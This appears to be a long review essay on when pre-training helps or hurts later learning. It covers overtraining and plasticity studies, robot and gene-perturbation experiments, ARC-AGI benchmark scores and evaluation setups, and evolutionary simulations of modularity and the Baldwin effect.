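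To find out why longer pre-training can make a fine-tuned model worse, researchers pre-trained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its performance. Early in pre-training, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later the fragility grows faster. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so past some point more pre-training makes the fine-tuned model worse.

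Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower during pre-training. Two of the models they studied, with 3 and 8 billion weights, had trained at a constant learning rate until a late decay phase. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In the smaller model, forgetting during fine-tuning also jumped at that point. If this explanation is right, a long run does little harm in itself, and engineers could shorten the decay phase to reduce the fragility.

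Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is not strong enough to prove cause and effect. Springer and colleagues' small models also pose a difficulty for Rofin and colleagues' account, because the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet longer runs still produced more fragile models. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two findings may be compatible.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model gradually loses the ability to learn new things. They trained models of 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, for 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which is unrelated to any of them, and measured how quickly it learned. Earlier training helped with Vietnamese at first, and English helped more than any other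 language. After enough rounds, every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. Three of the models also trained on a mix of all eight languages, and the same thing happened.

Larger models trained on more tokens before declining, and that number grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.83. Extended to larger models, this rule predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens at one billion weights and after about 9 trillion at 7 billion weights. Both figures are consistent with what Springer and colleagues saw, but the match may be partly luck, since the rule comes from much smaller models and the two problems are not clearly the same. Rofin and colleagues think that overtrained models change too easily and so forget, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured models that had become slower to learn.

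Rofin and colleagues found that with a lower learning rate in fine-tuning, a model can fit the new data equally well and forget less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reduces forgetting by mixing some of the old data back in. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), changing gradually from the pre-training objective to the fine-tuning one also reduced the effect of overtraining, so how training moves between the two objectives matters as well as the starting weights. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) instead applies a stronger penalty on large weights during pre-training, which gave better results after fine-tuning at each of three learning rates. The model that did best in pre-training was not always the best one to fine-tune, much as Kornblith and colleagues had found for images.

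### Robots

Robots are a natural case for pre-training because a person usually has to guide the machine through each example by hand. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, pre-trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. It then fine-tuned the network on single tasks and compared it with networks trained only on those tasks.

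Small differences in how a cup stands on a table can change the result of a robot trial, so the team ran about 1,800 trials on real robots under strict rules. The order was random, and the person running each trial did not know which network controlled the robot. Before each trial, this person matched the scene to a reference image laid over the camera's view.

On five new simulated tasks, the pre-trained network needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a network trained from scratch. On a real robot that had to lay a breakfast table, the pre-trained network did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the network trained from scratch did with all of them, and the latter never completed the task.

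The gains were less consistent from task to task. Complete successes were rare on the five hard real-world tasks, and the pre-trained network had a statistically clear lead in success rate on only two. It led on four when the team counted how many steps of each task the robot finished. Pre-training helped more when the team altered the scene. Among 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pre-training, the fine-tuned network clearly beat the one trained from scratch on 10 with altered scenes and on 3 under normal conditions.

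Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned network's one clear failure was turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, far less often than the network trained from scratch, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never moved. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained network was usually no better than single-task networks and sometimes worse. The team also found that it had scaled the pre-training data incorrectly, which may have hurt the pre-trained network's performance.

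Results from 2026 are mixed. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) fine-tuned a robot hand on one to two hours of real demonstrations per task, and pre-training in simulation gave better average progress than training from scratch on all five tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested a critic, a network that scores how promising an action is. On new scenes and objects, a critic pre-trained on 64 tasks initially did much better than one trained from scratch, but it lost this advantage within one round of training and then did worse.

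In *EBench* (2026), models trained from scratch succeeded in 89–92% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0 Hard, a simulated benchmark, compared with 58–77% for pre-trained models. The models also differ in design, so we can't tell whether design or pre-training caused the gap. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues at Toyota say that large robot models still generalise poorly because the available demonstrations cover too few situations.

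### When a simple formula does better

A pre-trained network's advantage over a copy trained from scratch means little if both perform badly. The best-known example comes from biology, where several groups have pre-trained large networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping to predict how switching a gene on or off affects a cell.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five such models, and two other deep-learning models, with deliberately crude methods. In one test, experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half. The crude method assumed that the effects of two genes multiply. If raising gene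 A doubles the activity of a third gene, and raising gene B triples it, the method predicts that raising both will multiply it by six.

All the models had substantially larger errors than this. They were also no better at finding gene pairs with surprising joint effects than a method that always predicts "no change". For single genes the models had not seen, none consistently beat predicting the average response to the other genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

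They then put the gene representations from two pre-trained models into a simple linear model. This linear model did as well as or better than one of the full pre-trained models, but it did not consistently beat a linear model that used only the target data. Pre-training on the large cell atlases, which record cells without any intervention, was only slightly more useful than random numbers. Pre-training on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line consistently helped, even though this source was much smaller than the atlases.

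At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). *Systema* similarly found that averages over past experiments performed about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

The main reply is about how to measure success. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that the pre-trained models perform better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and that "the jury is still out". The measure should depend on what a biologist wants to do with the prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, so their result may not hold for healthy tissue.

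Comparing a pre-trained network only with the same network trained from scratch can also overstate the value of pre-training. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) tested pre-trained models on electrical signals from muscles. Pre-training improved accuracy in 106 of 171 such comparisons, or 62%, far below the 98% that Kornblith and colleagues found for photographs. The benefit depended strongly on the model. When both were trained from scratch, a small recurrent network with about 2.4 million weights also beat one much larger transformer on 16 of 19 datasets. Some large designs are poorly suited to small datasets, so pre-training may look valuable partly because it makes up for a weakness that a smaller network doesn't have.

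### Detecting and explaining negative transfer

A lower score after pre-training is not enough to establish negative transfer, because training involves chance. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) tests whether models can tell signs of pain from other signals in infants when the training data come from a different collection. It covers 30 combinations of model and collections. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of these would look significant by luck, so the study adjusts for the number of tests. It also resamples whole groups of related recordings, because recordings from the same group are not independent evidence. Of the 30 transfers, 18 were still significantly negative.

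The same study shows why one training run is not enough. It fine-tuned a model three times with different random seeds and got scores of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38 out of 1, so the first run alone would have looked like a success. A linear probe on frozen features was steadier, and with up to 50 labelled examples it did at least as well as a model first adapted to unlabelled target data.

Researchers first described negative transfer in simple classifiers, according to *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025), and have since found it in many settings. They usually attribute it to a mismatch between source and target, and try to prevent it by giving more weight to the relevant source data or filtering out the harmful features. Results from *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) suggest that relevance alone is not enough. It pre-trained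 networks on four families of equations that describe physical systems and tested them on a related family. Training from scratch was better when two or more example simulations of the target system were available. With 16, the error was 0.094 from scratch and 0.186 after pre-training.

Part of the cause may be how the networks used the examples. Those that adapted to examples given as input, without changing their weights, hardly improved as the number of examples grew, while networks trained from scratch improved quickly. Four source families may also be too few for the network to learn what varies between equations, as the theory of diverse source tasks would predict. The paper limits its conclusion to this case.

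In other cases the source data were suitable, but the state of the pre-trained weights or the way fine-tuning changed them caused the damage. Fine-tuning can distort good features, and long pre-training can make them fragile. The robot critic's early lead suggests that its source tasks were relevant, but its developers suspect that it had lost the ability to keep learning. Of two cases with similar scores, one may therefore need a different source task and the other gentler fine-tuning.

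### The conditions that recur

The amount of target data matters in almost every comparison, but the point at which training from scratch catches up differs enormously:

| Target task | Source of pre-training | When training from scratch caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a physical system | Related equations | At 2 simulations |
| Identifying aircraft | ImageNet | At about 1,600 photographs |
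| Detecting objects in COCO | ImageNet | Between 3,500 and 10,000 photographs |
| Predicting Python, about 1 million weights | English text | Above 100 million characters |
| Laying a breakfast table with a robot | Over 500 robot tasks | Not even with nearly 7 times as many demonstrations |

These numbers don't give a general threshold, partly because a photograph and a robot demonstration contain very different amounts of information. The threshold also depends on how close the source and target are, which is hard to judge in advance. Pre-training on related equations hurt, while pre-training on English helped models learn an unrelated language. A pilot experiment is therefore safer than intuition, and Hernandez and colleagues note that a few cheap training runs are enough to estimate how close two kinds of data are.

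Whether pre-training wins usually depends more on the strength of the baseline than on the length of pre-training. Overtraining lowered performance by a few per cent relative to a shorter run, in a model that was small for the amount of text it had seen. He and colleagues erased a lead of 3.5 points by training the detector that started from scratch for longer, and in the gene experiments a rule that needs no neural network was enough to erase the advantage of pre-training.

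## How deployed models cope with unfamiliar tasks

When engineers compare pre-training with training from scratch, they usually choose the target task in advance and supply examples of it. People who use a commercial language model give it tasks that its developers never saw, often with few or no examples, which better tests whether pre-training produces a general learner. The most useful public record of how models handle such tasks comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019 while he was a researcher at Google. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, runs the tests.

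### What the puzzles take for granted

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A fair comparison between a person and a machine therefore requires both to have roughly the same knowledge and amount of practice.

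People get their starting knowledge from evolution. Chollet took his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that infants start with four sets of assumptions. They expect objects to hold together, persist and affect each other by contact, and they expect some things to be agents with goals. They can compare and add small numbers, and they have a sense of distance, direction, inside and outside. Chollet thinks the list has to be short, because natural selection can build in knowledge only of things that stay stable for a very long time.

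Evolution also gave people strategies for learning, which Chollet wanted to measure. His puzzles require only the four sets of assumptions, not language or facts, so differences in score should come from the strategies. If a model solved the puzzles without practice, its training would have given it something that serves the same purpose, which would support the idea that pre-training can substitute for evolution.

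In one puzzle, each example input is a grid of coloured cells with the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the matching output, the line continues until it touches the obstacle and then bounces off. The test-taker must infer this rule from about three examples, then draw the whole output for a new input, cell by cell. People find this easy because they already have the idea of a moving object hitting another.

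ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 set, takes people about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played one move at a time on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover what the moves do and what counts as winning.

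The foundation scores each level of a game by comparing the model's moves with those of a typical successful human tester:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{model's moves}}\right)^2$$

A model that needs 20 moves where the human needed 10 scores 25%. The ratio of human moves to model moves cannot exceed 1.15, and testers end a run at about five times as many moves as the human needed. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of five levels, in the same number of moves as the human, scores 1/15 (6.7%) for that game.

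### The scores since 2020

For years, larger pre-trained models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder, and the paper that introduced it reported a score of only 3% for o3 in May 2025. The later scores in the table come mostly from the ARC Prize leaderboard, which lists the best result in each model family. The standard-setup scores for the two November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. The adapted setup lets a model keep its earlier reasoning in the way its developer intended.

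| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
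| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. A model would get that score by finishing the first level at human speed in about four of the 55 test games and failing everything else. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score in the adapted setup.

Smaller systems improved too. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 in the foundation's competition, where entries must work offline on limited hardware.

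### How much of the human lead remains

In late 2025, when the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, Sutskever and Karpathy both argued that models generalise much worse than people. That is no longer true of the best models on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, in its adapted setup, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after models could finish the games.

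Astra also kept notes that look like a worked-out theory of each game. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the moves still to make. With access to a programming tool, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, including one to find routes and another to check its predictions against what happened.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

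Sutskever's point about data still stands. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player makes inside a game but not the data a model trained on beforehand, which for Llama 3 equals about 5,000 human lifetimes of reading. By Chollet's definition, that experience counts against the model. Computation is also still expensive. Astra's adapted run at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332, an average of about $315 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses.

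It is also unclear how far the ability extends beyond the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but said the key question is how robustly it can build models of the world. ARC Prize has a similar reservation, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

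### Learning the puzzles without pre-training

Some researchers use the same puzzles to study data efficiency by starting from random weights. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer on only the puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, an even smaller network with 76,000 weights, trains on one puzzle at a time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set. By 2026, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

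In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote detectors for Core Knowledge ideas by hand and let an evolutionary search assemble programs that explain the examples. Their system used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

These scores are far below those of the best pre-trained models. Several are still higher than GPT-4o's 5% on the easier first version, although the exact sets of puzzles differ. A system can therefore get some of the structure that the puzzles require without pre-training, either from the puzzles themselves or from a person who writes it down.

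### Memory between moves

The test setup strongly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%. The company found that the standard interface deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The interface also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew past 175,000 characters.

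OpenAI changed two settings, but not the model's weights, so that the model retained its reasoning and a summary replaced old material when space ran out. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model's apparent failure to transfer skills from mathematics to games was therefore partly a memory problem.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard interface without special settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. The foundation also thinks that a truly general system should manage its own notes. But human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the adapted setup is closer to the conditions people are tested under.

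The software around a model can also contain human knowledge of the test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95.35% on the public games without changing its weights. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and plan with it. When the model scored poorly on a game, they reran the game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score.

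The public games are a weak test, however. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software that researchers at Duke University had designed around three of the games. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game.

### Reasoning at answer time

Models can also use more computation on each problem. The preview of o3 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet and colleagues report that software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. This kind of search doesn't change the model's weights, and they say it works only if the model already knows enough about the kind of task.

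GPT-6 Astra's results show that when causes interact strongly, the score can't be divided neatly among them. In the standard setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, where the model could remember what it had worked out, the same change lifted its score only from 98.0% to 98.6%, and the model scored 96.7% even with the effort set to "none".

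### Practice on similar tasks

The puzzles measure learning only if the model has not practised on similar ones. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training data for the o3 preview included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Developers can also have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, very little in a test would be unfamiliar to the model.

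*ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The model must have been trained on ARC data, but this does not show how much that helped it with the private puzzles. The foundation responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the 25 public ones. A company could still train a model on many invented games, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

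Companies now follow pre-training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, so how much transfer a model's gains show depends on what it practised. A model that gets better at unfamiliar games after practising programming has carried something general from one domain to another, but the same gain after practising invented games may be much narrower. Chollet and colleagues lean towards the narrow reading. They say that reasoning models do well where pre-training covers the subject and a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming contests. But companies also have the most reason to train models in those domains, because checkable answers make reinforcement learning easy, so the pattern would look much the same whether or not the training also helped elsewhere.

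To separate the two explanations, researchers could take two copies of a pre-trained model, train one with reinforcement learning on a single domain such as logic puzzles, and test both on unrelated tasks with the same setup and amount of computation. Leaderboards seldom include such a pair because they rank finished products.

### What is left for pre-training

Pre-training alone cannot explain the gains. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the newest base models, which are pre-trained but do no extended reasoning, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But pre-training may be necessary for the highest scores, because reinforcement learning and answer-time reasoning build on the weights it produces.

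The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is hard to trace to any one change in training. With memory settings much like those of the adapted setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on harder private ones. Settings can't explain most of that difference, so the new model itself must be better. But in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and all three changed between the two releases.

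*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's. It combined an open pre-trained model with reinforcement learning, repeated revision of answers, and files in which the agent recorded the rules it had confirmed. Frieder credits the result to many choices that support each other, so even full knowledge of a system may not yield a simple explanation of its performance.

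To isolate the effect of pre-training, researchers need models that differ only in that stage, such as the copies of OLMo-1B that Springer and colleagues took from different points in one training run. Nobody outside the companies that built the models at the top of the ARC-AGI table has such copies of them.

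## Simulated evolution: when reusable structure arises

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with one stage left out, but researchers can rerun a small evolutionary search many times, changing one condition each time. They have used such simulations to find out when selection produces parts that later generations can reuse. It is not obvious that it ever should, because selection favors what works now, and being easy to adapt to a future task gives a design no advantage until that task arrives.

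### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that reusable parts evolve when organisms keep facing old sub-problems in new combinations, a condition they called "modularly varying goals". For example, an animal that moves to a new habitat still has to digest food and avoid predators, though the details differ. Kashtan and Alon tested the idea by evolving simulated logic circuits. When the goal kept changing in this way, the circuits became modular, with many connections within clusters and few between them, but circuits evolved under a fixed goal did not.

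Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, then asked whether such a history helps with goals that a population has never met. Each candidate in their main simulation was a string of bits that encoded the wiring of a circuit with four inputs and one output. The first goal was

$$(x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{ OR }\ (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so the circuit should output "true" if either pair contains a mismatch. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which its output was correct. Every 20 generations the goal switched, for example by changing one XOR to EQ, which is true when the two inputs match. This change reverses the correct output for 8 of the 16 inputs, so a circuit that was perfect for the old goal scores 50% on the new one. The runs lasted 100,000 generations.

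After a few thousand generations, the circuits could adapt to a switch in goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. At a few positions in the genome, one mutation could now turn a whole XOR part into an EQ part. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal needed about twelve times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

Quick recovery could simply reflect memory of the old goals. To test for reuse, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of candidates from the two kinds of history, set a new goal, and recorded whose descendants took over. They repeated the test with simulated RNA molecules, where the goal was to fold into a particular shape.

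| New goal | System | Runs won by candidates with a varied history |
|---|---|---|
| Old sub-goals in a new combination | Circuits | 75% |
| Old sub-goals in a new combination | RNA | 68% |
| One sub-goal never seen before | Circuits | 70% |
| Chosen at random | Circuits | About 50% |

For RNA, a varied history gave no significant advantage when one sub-goal was new. Even the best result in the table is moderate, since a population with no advantage would win half the time.

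Evolving under varied goals therefore helped only when the new goal shared structure with the old ones. Transfer learning has the same requirement, because the theorems on task diversity assume that the source tasks together use every shared feature. A fixed goal is like a single source task. Tangled circuits that solve it are far more common than modular ones and equally fit, so the search usually finds a tangled one. When Parter and colleagues varied the goals without keeping common sub-goals, the populations at best remembered the old goals and adapted poorly to new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) treats the capacity to adapt as generalisation in the sense used in learning theory.

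The adaptable circuits used more gates than the smallest circuits that could do the same job. When the goal stopped changing and selection slightly favoured smaller circuits, the populations lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

### A cost on connections

Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal when connections are penalised, as they are in a brain, where every connection takes up space and energy. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed an object on both its left and right halves. In one group of 50 runs, selection favoured only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured shorter total wiring, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

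After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost were much more modular than those without. Modularity, usually measured by comparing the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance, was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without. Left and right inputs fell into separate clusters in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The typical network with the cost answered all 256 possible patterns correctly, while the typical network without it answered 98% correctly, perhaps because the networks with the cost had fewer values to tune.

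Clune and colleagues then changed the task from "both sides" to "either side". To see why a modular network adapts easily, suppose that one cluster outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not, a second does the same for the right, and the final unit answers "yes" if

$$\text{left} + \text{right} + b \ge 0$$

With $b = -1$, the sum reaches zero only if both sides have an object, while with $b = +1$ one object is enough. Changing $b$ therefore switches the network from "both" to "either", whereas a tangled network may have no single number that does this. In the simulation, networks with a connection cost adapted to this switch in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. For the switch from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

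This result complicates the parallel with diverse source tasks, because a suitable inductive bias made the networks adaptable without a varied history. Selection never rewarded adaptability here, but networks with less wiring tend to be modular, and this made them adaptable. A penalty on large weights during pre-training, which improved later fine-tuning in some language models, may be loosely related. In the evolution experiment, however, the new task used exactly the same two sub-problems as the old one. This is the easiest kind of transfer, and the experiment does not show that less wiring helps on tasks with different parts.

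### Whether nature meets the conditions

Clune and colleagues question how much of the modularity in nature comes from changing goals, since nobody knows how many environments change by recombining sub-problems, or whether they do so often enough. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) compared the networks of chemical reactions in different species of bacteria. The networks tended to be more modular in species from changing environments. This correlation is some evidence that changing goals produce modularity, but species from changing and stable habitats also differ in other ways.

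According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), changing goals produce modules only at certain rates of change, and not in some types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), which simulates hosts and parasites, the target kept alternating but modules did not evolve at any setting. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes how modules can evolve without changing goals. In a body with many cell types, one genome has to produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving the old ones, and modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other.

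A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient under the simulation's assumptions, but not how often natural conditions meet those assumptions or which of several sufficient mechanisms shaped real brains. The experimenters also chose every goal in advance, so these simulations don't test searches that create their own problems. Searches without a preset goal are rarer. One example is the website Picbreeder, where visitors bred whatever images they found interesting.

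### The Baldwin effect

In the simulations described so far, candidates do not learn during their lifetimes. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could steer evolution even though parents do not pass on what they have learned. An animal born with part of a useful instinct can learn the rest and survive, so selection can favour the partial instinct before the complete one has evolved.

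Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested this with an organism that has 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings of these connections is useful. Every other setting is worthless, even if 19 of the connections are right, so, as with Valiant's parity rules, fitness doesn't indicate when a partial solution is close.

Each connection has a gene of one of three types. A 1 fixes the connection correctly, a 0 fixes it wrongly, and a question mark leaves it to learning. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details needed for the arithmetic. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are question marks. There are 1,000 individuals, and each makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its question marks. An individual that finds the right combination after $i$ guesses stops there, and has the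 fitness

$$F = 1 + \frac{19 \times (1{,}000 - i)}{1{,}000}$$

An individual that never finds it has a fitness of 1, and one whose genes are all 1s has a fitness of 20.

An individual with even one 0 cannot succeed. The chance of having none is

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.0032$$

or about 0.3%, so about three of the first 1,000 individuals can reach the solution by trial. On average they have about 13 question marks, and roughly one in six of them will succeed within 1,000 guesses. The chance that somebody succeeds in the first generation is therefore about 40%. If every gene were a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, it would be 0.1%.

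Selection can begin to act after the first success. The table shows what happens to individuals with no 0s as 1s replace their question marks.

| Question marks left | Average guesses needed | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 4 | 16 | Almost 100% | 19.7 |
| 0 | None | Correct from birth | 20 |

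Learning turns an isolated spike in fitness into a hill. Each additional correct gene shortens the search and raises fitness, although nothing the individual learns is passed to its genes. The hill flattens near the top, where replacing the fifth question mark raises fitness by less than 2%. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a rerun in which the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. Hinton and Nowlan ran theirs for 50 generations, and about 45% of the genes were still question marks at the end. Turney reports a later run of 500 generations in which the question marks became rarer but never vanished.

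Hinton and Nowlan also claimed that a population that reproduces sexually could not solve the problem without learning, because mating would break up a correct set of genes as soon as it appeared. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this is wrong. Each child takes the genes up to a random cut from one parent and the rest from the other. A fully correct parent and a random one produce a fully correct child about once in 19 matings. A fully correct individual mates 20 times as often as the others, so it has on average 20/19, or about 1.05, fully correct children, which is just enough for the set to spread. In simulations without learning, the correct set took over the population in 14 of 100 runs, in under 150 generations.

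Learning therefore makes success faster and more reliable in this model, but evolution can sometimes succeed without it. Cooperation can also build the hill. Houghton replaced learning with groups of four that succeeded if, at each position, at least one member had the correct gene, and the number of correct genes again rose quickly. Houghton calls the simulation a demonstration rather than a proof. Hinton and Nowlan add that biologists who think natural problems already have gentle slopes will find the effect of little interest.

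Turney describes the process as a change of inductive bias. Question marks are a weak bias that leaves the organism open to many solutions, and 1s are a strong bias towards one of them. In a stable world, evolution should move from weak bias to strong. So the Baldwin effect by itself doesn't produce a general learner. The model has a single task, and evolution gradually builds in the answer to it. For evolution to preserve an ability to learn, as Patel thinks it did in humans, tasks would have to keep changing too fast for the genes to follow.

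### The genomic bottleneck

Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection its own gene, but the human genome is far too small to do this for the human brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could record their wiring about 2,000 times over. For larger brains, the genome has to hold rules for wiring. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck" in *Brain Wiring through the Genomic Bottleneck*. He argued in 2019 that animals function soon after birth mainly because of this inherited wiring, and less because of clever learning than AI researchers tend to assume. Patel, by contrast, stressed an inherited way of learning.

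Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can encode a working network. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label. A second, much smaller network, the "genome", receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole large network. In each round, the large network trains briefly on a task, and then the genome network trains to reproduce the resulting weights. The weights it generates become the large network's starting point for the next round.

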